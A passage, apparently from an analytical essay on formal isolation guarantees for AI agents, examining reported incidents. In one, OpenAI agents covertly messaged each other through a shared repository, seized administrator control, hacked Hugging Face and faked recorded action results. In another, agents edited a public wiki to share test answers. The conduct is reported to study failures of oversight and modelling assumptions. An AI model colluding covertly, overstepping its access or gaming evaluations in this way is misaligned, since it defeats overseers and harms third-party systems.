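OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the new repository of 6 July contained none of the old messages. OpenAI had also restricted what agents could request from it. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages through the repository again. About five hours later, another agent, which didn't know about the first board, started what became the main one.

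The earlier boards had stored messages in files. The new one used the names of folders, which are easier to overlook.

The agents didn't need the old messages to come up with the idea again, so the wipe only delayed them, as an occasional wipe does in the commit game.

OpenAI thinks that training probably made the repository a more obvious choice when the evaluation began. It says that the internal research model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board existed. In its training records, OpenAI found that some agents had learned to use improvised channels and that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

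This weakens one reason for thinking of these agents as stateless. The weights are fixed during an evaluation, but they change in training, so what worked in one training run can influence how the model behaves in later ones. The rebuilt repository had no record of May and June, but those months had still shaped the model. As with the learners in the prisoner's dilemma, a proof about every memoryless strategy still holds. But it would have been wrong to argue that agents are unlikely to look for such a channel after a wipe.

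This habit could have developed even if training didn't reward agents for helping later runs. An agent that asks for a missing file and gets it can benefit within the same run, so ordinary rewards can reinforce asking and reading. Those rewards are a weaker explanation for why an agent would help others when doing so leaves it worse off.

### Which guarantees the repository would have emptied

Once agents could see one another's installations, one agent's actions could change what another saw in the repository. This violated noninterference between the containers. A modeller who took the test's design at face value would have assumed noninterference by putting each agent in a separate container and treating the repository as a fixed supply of software.

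The assumption would have supported proofs about what the agents cannot force, for example that no group of isolated agents can combine discoveries from different runs. Such proofs would have been vacuous for OpenAI's system. As in the message game, giving each agent perfect recall wouldn't have fixed the model.

Notes alone leave a can-prevent guarantee intact, but the agents also took control of the repository itself more than once and used it to reach the internet. A proof that OpenAI could keep them away from outside systems would have assumed that the repository only delivered packages. This assumption is a dynamics omission, so the proof would have been vacuous too.

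OpenAI's account includes two other events of this kind. Agents got the repository to store their own version of a program under a name that evaluations trusted, much as the agent in the earlier example edits the clean-up script. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. Then, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator control. A coalition defined as all instances of one model would have excluded these agents.

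On 27 June the responders had found the message board and could have stopped the evaluation, but they didn't. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of the agents' communication at the time. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The outside researchers did not assess that claim.

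These observations don't show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. In the company's own preliminary tests, the instructions it uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

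Most of the tested agents never used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used the board were at most 6%. A low rate matters for estimating risk, but even one success disproves a claim that no strategy succeeds.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and OpenAI set the scope of their work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July but say that they concentrated on the last week. Their remit did not include the message boards of May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the quality of its safeguards. The only detailed account of those comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest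 in how the story looks.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that some decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

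The records have gaps. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts are missing short passages, partly because of container resets. In at least 96, agents had faked the recorded results of some actions. The fakes they found were all small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. Their copy of the message board dates from 20 July, the day after agents had regained administrator control, so the researchers can't rule out that agents changed or deleted messages.

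Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. One of these analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and an analysis agent's summary didn't make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had been too critical, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The researchers found no lies in the analysis but aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

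These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages and the figure of about 1,200 agents rest largely on simple text searches, but the agents' motives are less certain. The finding that 97 of 100 agents joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer comes from an automatic classification that the researchers didn't check in detail. The failure of isolation is the best-supported finding, since the messages survive and OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its own investigation. It is also the only one of these findings a modeller needs to reject the assumption of isolated runs.

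### Posts on a public wiki

In the other unplanned case, the shared storage belonged to strangers. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors published on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a 25-year-old German-language wiki. People had edited that wiki only 20 times in the past decade. The agents gave themselves more than 3,700 different names in the posts, but one agent could have used several names, so this doesn't establish how many agents there were.

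The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. An agent had plenty of time for the first question, nearly 16 minutes in one example. It then had a long break, during which it could do research but didn't know the remaining questions. After that, it had only a short time to answer each one, such as 65 seconds. Many agents received questions that others had already answered.

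Von Arx and colleagues conclude that the agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it. The agents nevertheless made their first successful edit to the wiki on 24 May, and at first they posted lists of useful links. On 16 June they began addressing one another directly and exchanging answers, and they made about 13,000 edits in the following week. They especially sought to learn the next question early, because they could then use the break to prepare for it.

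The situation closely resembles the message game. One agent has already seen a question that another will have almost no time to answer, and a wiki page serves as the shared bit.

A formal model of this test would have let the agents view pages and assumed that viewing changes nothing. That false assumption would have undermined any claim about what isolated agents cannot force, such as the claim that no agent can learn a follow-up question before the test presents it. The test's designers presumably relied on something like that claim when they interpreted the scores. A guarantee that the developer could keep its agents from altering public websites would also have been vacuous, because the model ignored the changes that viewing a page actually caused.

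The authors infer that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Many agents used names that refer to the company, but an agent can call itself anything, and some posed as the wiki's moderators. About 98.5% of the edits on the main wiki came from addresses of Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many others use. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-fetching tool. This is better evidence that OpenAI's models were involved, although a customer could have been running them.

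The collusion.wiki report gives further reasons to think that OpenAI was running the agents itself. The activity lasted about six weeks on a scale that would have been expensive for an outsider, and the report found no public benchmark that contained the tasks. Visitors from addresses connected to OpenAI first opened the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. A later version of the report attributes these visits to OpenAI employees. This evidence makes the inference plausible, but OpenAI's internal records would settle it much more firmly.

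Those records would also contain the agents' reasoning, which is missing from the wiki. The authors can show what the agents posted but not why, and they don't know whether the tasks were part of training or a test. They believe these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They say the reports OpenAI and METR published in August don't explicitly mention the wiki.

The wiki's administrator noticed the posts and began deleting them. One agent noticed the deletions and made a backup page that would survive longer than the others. The wiki also keeps a history of all but the shortest edits, which Von Arx and colleagues used to reconstruct deleted pages. It is unknown whether any agent read that history. Even if the developer had given every run a fresh disk, the messages would still have been there for the next agent, because they were on somebody else's server.
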